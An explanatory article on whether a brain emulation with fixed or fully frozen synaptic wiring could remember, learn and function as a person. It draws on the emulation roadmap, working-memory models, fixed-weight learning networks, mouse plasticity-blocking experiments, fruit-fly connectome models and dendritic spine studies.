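# Whether a brain emulation with frozen wiring could function as a person

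## What is frozen in an emulation with frozen wiring?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The usual plan is to preserve a brain, scan it in enough detail to show the finest branches of its neurons, turn the scan into a model of its cells and their connections, and run that model on a computer connected to a robotic or simulated body. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for this work, and researchers still use its definitions.

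Living brains constantly make and remove connections between their cells. Nobody knows the rules of this process well enough to reproduce it, so an early emulation might run for a few hours, or permanently, with its wiring fixed as it was when the brain was scanned. Whether such an emulation could think, remember and work as the original person did, and whether it would be a person at all, depends first on exactly what is frozen.

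Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reaches them through the same internal steps. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the memory itself or report that there was none. Freezing the wiring does not change this for old memories, because the emulation would retrieve them in the same way the brain did.

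### What a scan records

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and they pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse releases a chemical that binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and raises or lowers its voltage. If enough increases happen close together, the voltage reaches a threshold and the receiving neuron produces its own spike. "Wiring" here means which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It does not include synaptic strength, which is how strongly a signal crossing one synapse affects the receiving neuron.

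The scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells from section to section, and people correct its mistakes to produce a map of the wiring, called a connectome. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a large table in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, sometimes with a plus or minus sign to show whether the connection excites or inhibits. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues could report in 2025 was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, with some 16,000 cells, of which proofreaders had fully checked about a hundred.

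Mineault lists several things that a good count of synapses leaves out, including the exact strength of each synapse, the delay in crossing it and the electrical properties of each neuron. The strength may be recoverable from a synapse's size. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on mouse cortex by Holler and colleagues, in which size reliably predicted strength. A scan also misses the brain's activity at the time, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to lose anything held only in that activity and to have amnesia for the period just before the scan. They do not think the person would lose their identity, since people have recovered from cold-water near-drownings in which brain activity temporarily stopped.

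### What keeps changing in a living brain

The fastest changes are spikes, which take milliseconds. Short-term plasticity is a slower change in a synapse's effect that fades by itself. A synapse that has just fired several times may run low on neurotransmitter and transmit more weakly, or it may transmit more strongly. *Short-term plasticity and modulation of synaptic transmission at mammalian inhibitory cholinergic olivocochlear synapses* reports that the most common forms last hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and the slowest up to several minutes. Modellers handle short-term plasticity well, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it takes one to three extra numbers per synapse.

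Long-term potentiation, or LTP, is a lasting increase in the strength of an existing synapse after suitable activity. It develops over minutes to hours and can persist for days or longer. Its opposite, long-term depression, is a lasting decrease. In one common model of both, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. Most neuroscientists regard such changes as a basis of learning.

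Structural plasticity is the making of new synapses and the complete removal of old ones. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, small mushroom-shaped protrusions on the receiving neuron, and researchers can film these appearing and vanishing in living animals. In *Rewiring of adult neural networks*, Fauth, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that structural plasticity usually takes hours to days or longer, compared with milliseconds for neural activity. But they also cite experiments in which stimulation of the kind that produces LTP raised the number of synapses and spine precursors within a few minutes. Most spines in an adult brain, however, last for months.

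The birth of new neurons is slower still. In adults, it happens mainly in a few regions and takes more than a week. Consolidation is the process by which a new memory becomes stable over hours to years. The term describes what happens to the memory, which can involve several of the physical changes above. For instance, after learning, new spines that survive the following sleep tend to sit in clusters a few thousandths of a millimetre apart.

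### Two ways to freeze a brain

An emulation's builder can choose how much of this list to switch off. In a fixed-wiring emulation, synapses can change strength lastingly, but none appear or disappear. In a fully frozen emulation, nothing changes lastingly, and only neural activity and short-term plasticity vary.

| Process | Rough timescale | Fixed-wiring emulation | Fully frozen emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
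| Spikes | milliseconds | yes | yes |
| Short-term plasticity | tens of milliseconds to minutes | yes | yes |
| LTP and long-term depression | minutes to set in, days or longer to last | yes | no |
| Structural plasticity | minutes for the first growth, usually hours to days | no | no |
| Birth of new neurons | more than a week | no | no |
| Consolidation | hours to years | only as far as strengths can carry it | no |

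Three neurons are enough to see the difference. Suppose neuron A fires at the sound of a bell, B fires at the smell of food, and C makes the mouth water. C fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts, and so does B. The push that one neuron gives another is roughly

push = n × s × f

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is the lasting strength of each, and f is a short-term factor that rests at 1 and drifts back to 1 after any disturbance. Let every synapse have a strength of 3 millivolts. B has four synapses onto C, so the smell of food gives a push of 12 and the mouth waters. A has two synapses onto C, so the bell gives a push of 6 and nothing happens. A has no synapses onto B.

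If ringing the bell in a rapid burst raises f at A's synapses to 1.7, the push on C becomes 10.2 and the mouth waters. A few minutes later, f is back at 1 and the bell has no effect again. A fully frozen emulation can respond in this way to what has just happened, but it doesn't keep a lasting trace.

If the bell is then paired with food many times, LTP doubles the strength of A's two synapses onto C. The push is now 12, and the bell alone still makes the mouth water the next day. A fixed-wiring emulation can learn this, but a fully frozen one cannot. If the living brain also grows four new synapses from A to B, the bell alone brings the smell of food to mind. Neither emulation can copy that step, because n is zero between A and B, and zero times any strength is zero. But a real brain has many more than three neurons, and A might already reach B through others whose synapses can strengthen,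 so a fixed-wiring emulation might still learn the association without a direct connection. How often such indirect routes exist is an empirical question.

Almost completely frozen models of the fruit fly brain already exist. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model from a scan of a fly's brain wiring, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every synapse the same size of effect and adjusted only that number by hand. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in 1 run out of 100. They also stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model one at a time and predicted that 11 of them would trigger this movement. In living flies, 10 of the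 11 did.

In 2026 the company Eon Systems joined this model to a virtual body that walks to food, grooms and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists plasticity and learning as "largely missing". The shuffling test is good evidence that wiring alone can produce some behaviour. The walking body is much weaker evidence, because separately trained controllers move the legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also describes a network based on a worm's connectome that can drive a virtual fly's body. The fly results are also weak evidence about people because, as Mineault notes, much of what a fly's brain does depends on wiring that is nearly the same from fly to fly, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

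### A missing synapse and a synapse of zero strength

In the formula above, the push is zero if either n or s is zero, so removing a synapse has the same effect as reducing its strength to zero. Fauth and colleagues report that many modellers have treated structural plasticity as a special case of changing strengths. They agree that a network without the synapse and one with a zero-strength synapse are, to a first approximation, equivalent at one point in time, but they deny that the equivalence lasts.

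A learning rule that changes strengths can act on a synapse of zero strength but not on a missing one. Suitable activity can strengthen a zero-strength synapse again within minutes. Forming a new synapse usually takes much longer, and is possible only where a branch of the sending neuron passes close enough to a branch of the receiving one. The adult brain has "silent" synapses, which normally have no effect when a signal arrives. They are found on filopodia, thin protrusions that make up as much as 30% of all protrusions on the receiving branches. *Silent synapses in pain-related anterior cingulate cortex* recounts that Vardalaki and colleagues found them in adult visual cortex in 2022. *Learning with filopodia and spines* describes how a stimulation protocol that left mature spines unchanged strengthened these synapses, and how some filopodia began to look like spines within minutes.

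A fixed-wiring emulation can imitate the loss of a connection by reducing the synapse's strength to zero, and it can later reverse that loss, but it cannot imitate the gain of a connection where the scan showed none. Silent synapses would let it gain some working connections, provided that whoever interprets the scan counts them as synapses.

Builders might try to get around the problem by putting a placeholder synapse, with zero strength, between every pair of neurons. One human-scale simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. A synapse for every ordered pair would take about 7 × 10²¹, or some 150 million times as many. Builders could cut the number drastically by allowing placeholders only where two branches nearly touch. They would still need a rule for which placeholders become active and when, and that rule would be a form of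 structural plasticity, so the emulation's wiring would no longer be fixed in any sense that matters.

### Why anyone would run one

Nobody has the rule for how wiring changes. A connectome comes from a single moment, so it doesn't show how the wiring was changing. Filming living tissue shows change, but only in small parts of a network. Fauth and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet predict where and when a particular synapse will form or vanish, and that modellers must treat these events as partly random. The known effects of activity don't follow a simple rule either. A brief burst of the right activity adds spines, while activity that stays high for a long time removes them. Silencing neurons for more than eight hours has made spines grow in some experiments, but in others long silencing has made them disappear.

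The rules for lasting changes in strength are better understood, though Zanichelli and colleagues warn that these too are hard to study, because the changes take hours to days and depend on chemical processes that are difficult to follow in living tissue. The fully frozen case therefore deserves attention as well as the fixed-wiring one. A team with a good scan but no trustworthy rule for change could reasonably leave change out. A wrong rule might well do more harm than none. For example, a rule that adds synapses wherever two neurons fire together reinforces itself, because the new synapses make the neurons fire together more. The team might not even want lasting change in copies meant to do one short job and then stop.

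Computing power is probably not the obstacle to modelling changes in wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom thought modelling the growth and retraction of branches and synapses would be technically complicated but would take little computing power compared with modelling neural activity.

Sandberg and Bostrom also say in their roadmap that an emulation could probably do without the birth of new neurons if it only had to function faithfully for a few days and did not have to show truly long-term consolidation or adaptation. This claim rests on how slowly new neurons arrive. Synaptic spines, however, can change within hours to days, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it likely that this remodelling matters for learning and adaptation even in an adult brain with no new neurons. The roadmap therefore offers no assurance that an emulation with fixed wiring would be faithful for a few days.

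### How much success is left

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out levels of success for emulation. The lowest levels are only data: a list of parts, a complete scan and a database that combines them. Level 3 is a model that produces the right kind of basic brain activity, such as a waking state or deep sleep, and frozen wiring does not rule that out.

Level 4 requires the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species, including long-term adaptation. A fully frozen emulation fails by definition, because it learns nothing that lasts. A fixed-wiring emulation does learn, but it also fails, because it cannot form new connections, which is part of how humans normally adapt. How far it falls short depends on how much of human learning needs new synapses.

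Zanichelli and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their plasticity scale has four levels: a completely static network, one with short-term plasticity, one with lasting changes in connection strength, and one with full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections. Only the last qualifies as what they call a minimal brain emulation. A fully frozen emulation is at the second level and a fixed-wiring emulation is at the third, so neither qualifies. They add that meeting this minimum does not show how accurate a model is.

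Level 5 requires an emulation to resemble a particular individual. Its activity must be more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and it must keep most of the original's memories and skills. The definition does not require it to form new memories, so a frozen emulation could reach level 5 while failing level 4, even though the roadmap places level 5 higher.

The sixth level has three parts, all of which remain open. Level 6a is the ability to fill a social role, such as doing every task in some normally human job. At the extreme, outsiders who knew the person could not tell the emulation's answers from the original's. How hard this is depends heavily on the role. Answering questions for an hour requires no lasting memory of the hour, but managing a project for a year does. The amnesic patient H.M. shows that a person can hold a conversation while keeping almost no memory of it.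 Level 6b is a mind with the same kind of conscious experience as the original. Level 6c is personal identity, meaning that the emulation is a continuation of the original person, who would have reason to care about its future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom did not examine any of the three, and were not sure how far success at levels 4 and 5 would settle them.

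## What can a brain do while its synapses do not change?

A fully frozen emulation can retain information about the past minute only in the firing of its neurons or in the short-term factor at each synapse. The kind of memory it is most likely to have is working memory, the small store that keeps a phone number or the beginning of a sentence ready for use. Most people can hold about four items in it, and H.M. still had it after he lost the ability to form lasting memories. Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain does this, and their theories require different things of the synapses.

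### Holding an item by continued firing

The older theory is that neurons hold an item in memory by continuing to fire. Suppose someone sees a flash on a screen and has to point to the place five seconds later. Neurons that respond to that place fire during the flash. If they also excite one another, they can keep firing after the flash ends.

Whether a group of neurons keeps firing after its input stops depends on how many further spikes each spike causes within the group. Suppose the number is 0.9 and one round of excitation takes 10 milliseconds. After a second, or 100 rounds, the activity has dropped to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting level (0.9¹⁰⁰). If the number is above 1, the firing grows until inhibition brings the number down to exactly 1, and then it stays level without any change in the synapses. A frozen emulation would get this ability from the scanned synapse strengths,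 so errors in the scan could weaken it. In a group whose number is barely high enough to sustain firing, strengths that are 10% too low would turn a memory of many seconds into one that fades within half a second.

*A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* (2017) notes that single neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fire much more variably than the theory predicts while an animal is remembering something. Other experiments suggest that a remembered item can survive pauses in the firing. These findings don't refute the theory, since neurons in a group might take turns firing, but they have led researchers to look for a form of storage that could last through such pauses.

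### Holding an item by short-term plasticity

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008), in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory*, proposed that the store is short-term plasticity itself. Their model gives each synapse two changing numbers. One, x, is the fraction of its neurotransmitter supply that is available. The other, u, is the fraction of the available supply that a spike uses. The synapse's effect is proportional to u × x, and the two numbers follow these equations:

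du/dt = (U − u)/τF + U(1 − u) × spikes

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τD − u × x × spikes

Here "spikes" stands for a sudden step each time the sending neuron fires. Each spike raises u (facilitation) and lowers x (depletion). Between spikes, u drifts back to its resting value U and x to 1. Mongillo and his co-authors set U to 0.2 and the time constants to 1.5 seconds for facilitation (τF) and 0.2 seconds for depletion (τD). The synapse therefore recovers from depletion long before its facilitation fades, and in between it transmits more strongly than usual.

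The bell example from the previous section shows how long this lasts. Neuron A gave C a push of 6 millivolts at rest, and C needed 10, so the short-term factor f must reach 1.67 for the bell to make the mouth water. The factor f is u × x divided by its resting value of 0.2. Here, A fires five spikes 20 milliseconds apart and then falls silent.

| Time since the burst | u | x | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
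| 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.69 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.58 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 1 second | 0.47 | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| 2 seconds | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 3 seconds | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 5 seconds | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

Immediately after the burst, the synapse is nearly empty and transmits weakly. A new spike from A can make C fire from about an eighth of a second until about two seconds after the burst. After that, the item is lost. A longer burst hardly helps, because u cannot exceed 1, and even starting from u = 1, f would fall below 1.67 after 2.7 seconds.

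Refreshing helps much more. If A fires one spike every second, u moves between 0.34 before each spike and 0.47 after it, and f never stays below 1.67 for more than a fraction of a second. The memory then lasts as long as the spikes continue. In the 2008 model, the neurons for an item excite one another, so a small input to the whole network makes the facilitated group fire together briefly. This burst makes the item available to the rest of the brain and refreshes the memory.

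Groups of neurons can fire in turn, each holding one item in working memory, but only a few groups fit into the cycle. Mi, Katkov and Tsodyks derived this limit mathematically in *Synaptic Correlates of Working Memory Capacity*. The limit is higher when synapses take longer to recover from depletion, relative to how long the current from a single spike lasts. A frozen emulation would therefore need accurate synaptic time constants as well as accurate synaptic strengths to hold as many items as the original person could.

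The time constant of 1.5 seconds is open to question. The published assessment of *Synaptic Encoding of Time in Working Memory*, a later extension of the model, puts facilitation at hundreds of milliseconds. With a τF of 0.5 seconds, the bell memory would last only about 0.6 seconds without a refresh. The extension adds augmentation, a longer-lasting form of enhancement, to explain how people can repeat a new sequence immediately after hearing it. It is still unclear how the brain would read the items out in the right order.

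A different objection is that facilitation depends only on the sending neuron. When A fires, f rises at all of A's synapses, whichever neurons they lead to. This can keep a familiar item ready, but it cannot record that a particular bell went with a particular face. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* instead relies on a rapid strengthening that depends on both neurons being active. If that strengthening fades by itself, a fully frozen emulation could include it, but the builders would need to know its rule, which a scan of dead tissue doesn't provide.

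### Learning with fixed strengths

Learning differs from holding an item because it changes how someone responds in future. A network can learn by changing only its activity, so a fully frozen emulation might still learn without LTP. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, can approximate most standard learning algorithms with every connection strength fixed. As a demonstration, they converted a network that learned by adjusting its connection strengths into one whose strengths stayed the same.

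Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, explain that signals circulating in loops store what the network has learned, much as short-term memory would, while the fixed connection strengths encode the procedure for learning it. The theorem shows that such networks are possible, but not that the human brain is one.

In a simple example, a network has to find out which of two levers pays out more often. Let L and R be the activity of two groups of neurons, one for the left-hand lever and one for the right-hand lever, measured from their resting level. After every trial, both activities shrink to 80% of their value. The activity for the chosen lever then rises by 1 if there was a reward and falls by 1 if there wasn't. The network chooses the right-hand lever with probability 1/(1 + e^(L − R)).

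| Trial | Choice | Reward | L afterwards | R afterwards | Chance of choosing right next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | left | no | −1.00 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | right | yes | −0.80 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 3 | right | yes | −0.64 | 1.80 | 92% |
| 4 | right | no | −0.51 | 0.44 | 72% |
| 5 | right | yes | −0.41 | 1.35 | 85% |
| 6 | right | no | −0.33 | 0.08 | 60% |
| 7 | right | no | −0.26 | −0.93 | 34% |

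Within three trials, the network becomes more likely to choose the right lever than the left. It still favours the right after one unrewarded choice, but shifts back towards the left after two in a row. The 80%, the steps of 1 and the formula for choosing stay the same throughout. L and R hold what the network has learned, and resetting them to zero returns the chance of choosing each lever to 50%. The network also forgets gradually, so an outcome from ten trials ago counts only about a tenth as much as the latest one.

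These numbers are hand-picked, but a network can also learn such a procedure through training. *Differentiable Bandit Exploration* (2020) describes the general form, in which one function computes the network's new state from its previous state, the last choice and the reward for that choice, and a second function turns the new state into probabilities for the next choice. Training adjusts both functions, which then stay fixed.

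Hochreiter and colleagues showed in 2001 that this works when the network is given the right answer after each attempt. They trained a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks, after which it could improve at a new task from the same family with its connection strengths held constant. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extended the method to tasks where the only feedback is whether the network got a reward. They trained a network on 20,000 two-lever games of 100 trials each, with new odds in every game, and reset its activity between games. Then they fixed the connection strengths and tested it on 300 new games.

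The network tried both levers and settled on the better one. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins method, which is optimal for this problem. These results come from the best five of 100 training set-ups, so they show what such a network can achieve rather than its usual performance. When Wang and colleagues removed the input that reported the reward, performance fell to chance, so the learning depended on recent results entering the network's activity.

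Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that part of the brain works this way. In their theory, the chemical dopamine slowly adjusts synapses in and around the prefrontal cortex over many tasks, until activity there can do the fast learning within each task. They tested a trained network, again with fixed connection strengths, on a game whose odds were sometimes stable and sometimes changed often. The network gave more weight to recent results when the odds were changing, as human players had in an earlier experiment. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the game was. It also had units that represented the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options, as neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex do. These similarities make the theory plausible, but a brain that learned by changing its synapses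 rapidly might show the same signals.

Changes in activity can also alter how strongly a neuron responds to its other inputs, which neuroscientists call its gain. In *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024), simulated networks use gain changes as another way to adapt without changing their connections, including to target positions left out of their training.

Prior training largely determines what a network with fixed connection strengths can learn. A network trained on games in which one lever was good whenever the other was bad found the better lever faster than one trained on unrelated levers, because training had built that relationship into its learning procedure. A frozen emulation of an adult would start with the learning procedures built into that person's synapses over a lifetime. How well those procedures would work on an unfamiliar problem is a separate question. The same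 question applies to large language models, which adapt within a conversation without changing their weights.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in mice. Thirsty mice chose between a left and a right spout. At any time, one spout was more likely to be loaded with water, for example with a probability of 0.6 against 0.1, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks, the mice learned to use recent rewards as a guide, and within each session they used this skill to work out which side was currently better.

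The researchers put a light-activated protein into neurons of the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that tracks how valuable things are. Under blue light, the protein blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need for LTP. This prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier strengthening in place. In a motor cortex test, the protein also suppressed the formation of new spines over days of learning. Because it blocked some structural plasticity as well as LTP, the experiment is a fair approximation of freezing one region.

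In one experiment, five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice, through 30 sessions of training. They started out like the five control mice but fell behind after the first few days, and they still relied less on past rewards in the last ten sessions. In another, five mice first learned the task normally, and the researchers then switched the light on in every other session. They tracked which side was better as well with the light on as with it off. Blocking plasticity slowed how mice learned the skill, but it had no detectable effect on how trained mice used the skill to learn something new within a session.

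Hattori and colleagues also briefly silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in about 13% of trials. The mice then largely ignored past rewards and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. The expert skill therefore needed activity in this region, even though it didn't need CaMKII-dependent plasticity there.

Hattori and colleagues trained artificial networks on the same task, keeping connection strengths fixed during each 500-trial session and updating them only between sessions. These networks also learned to follow the changes within a session. Earlier networks by Wang and colleagues used units with built-in gates that protect stored information, which real neurons lack. Hattori and colleagues used simple units without gates, so this kind of learning doesn't require them.

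The mouse experiment is the best direct evidence that an expert brain can learn within a session without lasting synaptic change, but it blocked only one form of plasticity in one region. Short-term plasticity remained, as the researchers note, but a fully frozen emulation would keep that too. The greater difficulty is that synapses in other regions could still change. After a trial in which the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced, the mice soon went back to using past rewards. If the record of those rewards had existed only in that region's firing, silencing should have erased it, so some of it was probably in other regions, where lasting plasticity may have helped to store it. A fully frozen emulation would lose lasting plasticity in every region, a case that Hattori and colleagues did not test.

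*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports that patterns of activity in rats' medial prefrontal cortex changed in specific and systematic ways as the rats learned a rule by which food sources ran out and then refilled. These recordings are consistent with the earlier findings, but they do not show whether the rats could go on applying the rule with all their synapses frozen.

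### Flies with fixed synapses

The fruit fly model of Shiu and colleagues simulates a whole brain with fixed synapses. It is even more limited than a fully frozen emulation because it has no short-term plasticity, so f is always 1. Its neurons rest at −52 millivolts and fire at −45 millivolts. The input from a spike fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds and the neuron's voltage with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so less than 1% of a disturbance remains after a tenth of a second unless loops of neurons keep firing. The one-second simulations tested how the brain turns a sensation into a movement and had little to do with memory.

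The model did well on that narrower question. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of its predictions with experiments, and 91% were right. One correct prediction was a discovery, that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to salt. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend their feeding tubes towards weak sugar water.

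The 91% accuracy may overstate how well the model predicts, because many of the predictions were that nothing would happen. In the test of 106 neuron types described earlier, only 14 types triggered the feeding movement. The model was right about 101 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Excluding this test, the model's overall accuracy is 84%.

The errors also show what a wiring diagram leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect, whereas many neurons in a living brain fire all the time and inhibiting them does have an effect. The model also lacks electrical connections between cells and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A wrong guess about a single transmitter can cause many errors. When the researchers treated glutamate as exciting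 neurons instead of inhibiting them, the rate of false alarms in the test of neuron types rose from 1% to 16%. A human emulation with perfectly frozen wiring could fail for any of these reasons, and that failure would not be evidence about whether it needed new connections.

In March 2026, Eon Systems announced its embodied version of this model as an upload. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, calls it a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The figure matches Shiu and colleagues' score for the brain model without a body, so it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly walks, forages or grooms.

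Eon Systems is more cautious in its technical account. The simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the simulation uses a few of them to control turning, speed, grooming and feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. A separate model of the fly's visual system feeds into the brain model, but the company calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The virtual fly also has no hunger or tiredness, so it lacks much of what makes a living fly respond differently to the same food at different times.

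The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, disputes the announcement in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that the brain model merely switches the body's ready-made routines on and off. Where the surroundings allow only one sensible action at a time, even a random signal might produce something that looks like a fly's behaviour. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* supports part of this argument. Researchers at the American research institute made a virtual fly walk and fly realistically without a copied brain, using an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

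The foundation's criticism applies more to the embodied fly than to the brain model inside it, whose predictions Shiu and colleagues checked against living flies. But neither the model nor the virtual body shows that a scan can preserve what a particular animal has learned. A better test would be to train a living fly to do something difficult, scan its brain and see whether the emulation could do it too. A fully frozen emulation could pass, since the fly would have learned the task before the scan.

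The Carboncopies Foundation would also require the emulation's internal activity to match a living brain's, both during a task and at rest. That is reasonable, but nobody can yet fully check whether an emulation meets this requirement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

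## How soon do memories and skills depend on new connections?

Mice grow new connections within an hour of practising a new skill, but they may not need them that soon. A brain could come to rely on new connections days after growing them, or never use many of them. Frozen wiring would begin to harm an emulation's memory only when memory starts to depend on growth. Researchers can see when spines grow by photographing them repeatedly, but they have to prevent or undo the growth to find out when it matters.

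### When new spines appear

When stimulation that produces LTP adds synapses within minutes, the sending neuron grows boutons just as quickly, according to Fauth and colleagues. Boutons are the swellings that release neurotransmitter. Much of the earliest growth does not last. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* (Runge, Cardoso and de Chevigny, 2020) reports that filopodia can appear and disappear in as little as ten minutes. In young mice, about 15% of filopodia soon became spine-like, and a fifth of those survived long term, so only about 3% of filopodia lasted.

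In *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories* (2009), Xu, Yu and colleagues taught one-month-old mice to reach for a single seed with one forepaw. Some of the animals' neurons made a fluorescent protein, so the team could photograph the same branches repeatedly through the skulls of the living mice. They compared pictures from the day before the first training session with pictures from within an hour after it. Trained mice had gained 10.6 new spines for every 100 they started with, and untrained mice had gained 4.7. Mice that reached for a seed too far away to grasp gained no more than untrained ones, so exercise alone did not cause the growth.

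Among the trained mice, the number of successful reaches accounted for about 77% of the variation in new spines. This is only weak evidence that the mice needed the spines, because they made those reaches during the session in which the spines were growing. How soon a new spine carries signals is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues think theirs were probably active, since new spines in brain slices respond to neurotransmitter much as mature spines of similar size do. *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories* (Yang, Pan and Gan, 2009) assumes that a spine that has existed for two days has probably made contact with a sending neuron.

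Yang and colleagues trained mice on a rotarod, a turning rod that speeds up until the animal falls off. Two days of training increased spine formation in the motor cortex of both young and adult mice, but running a similar distance on a slow rod did not. Mice that had already trained for two days grew extra spines over the next two days only if they had to learn something new, such as running backwards.

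Later work largely confirms this early growth. *Deficit in Motor Training-Induced Clustering, but Not Stabilization, of New Dendritic Spines* found it in normal mice after one day of training, but the effect was gone after eight days. In *Presynaptic supervision of cortical spine dynamics in motor learning*, a study of 20 mice, the mice got better at reaching over four days, and spine formation correlated with the improvement. But the growth does not happen everywhere. Runge and colleagues cite an experiment in which motor training raised spine formation over four days from about 6% to 14% in a deep layer of the motor cortex but made no clear difference in the layers above.

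Some learning removes connections instead. *Actin Cytoskeleton Role in the Maintenance of Neuronal Morphology and Long-Term Memory* describes mice that lost spines in one part of the frontal cortex when they learned to fear something, and gained spines there when they learned that the danger had passed. *Dynamics of dendritic spines in the mouse auditory cortex during memory formation* (2013) found that more spines formed when a sound and a shock came together, and more were lost when they came separately. A fixed-wiring emulation could imitate only the spine losses.

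Spine turnover before learning may matter too. *Rapid spine stabilization and synaptic enhancement* examined young finches just before and after they first heard an adult's song. Birds with more turnover before hearing the song later imitated it better, and their spines became more stable within 24 hours of hearing it. A constant supply of trial connections might therefore help an animal learn quickly. Neither kind of frozen emulation would have that supply, but a correlation in finches cannot show how much this would impair its learning.

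Sleep adds to the growth. According to *Sleep Spindles as Facilitators of Memory Formation and Learning*, Yang, Gan and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice formed new spines during non-REM sleep after motor training. Depriving mice of that sleep reduced spine formation. However, *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* notes that these experiments did not test whether the changes in spines tracked the changes in memory. Sleep loss can alter wiring within hours even without training. In *Sleep deprivation causes memory deficits by negatively impacting neuronal connectivity*, mice kept awake for five hours had about 18% fewer spines on neurons in part of the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming new memories of events.

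### Which of the new spines last

Xu and colleagues followed the spines that formed during the first four days of training and compared them with spines that formed over the same days in untrained mice.

| Days since training began | New spines remaining in trained mice | New spines remaining in untrained mice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 55% | 26% |
| 16 | 51% | 19% |
| 120 | 42% | 14% |

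Training also made older spines less stable, and by day 16 the total number had returned to the level in untrained mice. In the experiment that Runge and colleagues cite, trained mice gained 140 new spines per 1,000 existing ones in four days, and untrained mice gained 60. At the survival rates in the table, about 59 of those new spines would remain after four months in trained mice and 8 in untrained mice. By this rough calculation, learning to grasp a seed would have changed about one connection in 20 on these branches.

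Yang and colleagues found much lower survival. More than three-quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks, and only 2 out of 42 lasted three months. The amount of practice may explain part of the difference, since Xu and colleagues trained their mice for 16 days, and Yang and colleagues found that longer training preserved more spines. Chance may also have contributed, because 2 out of 42 is compatible with a true survival rate of about 1% to 16%.

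Whether new spines last appears to matter more than how many form. In the rotarod experiment, the proportion of spines that formed in the first two days and were still present on day 7 correlated strongly with the rod speed each mouse could manage that day (r = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The total number of new spines gained over the week did not correlate with performance (r = −0.13). But performance correlated just as strongly with the loss of old spines (r = 0.94), so we can't tell from these correlations whether the mice relied on gaining spines, losing them or something else that accompanied both.

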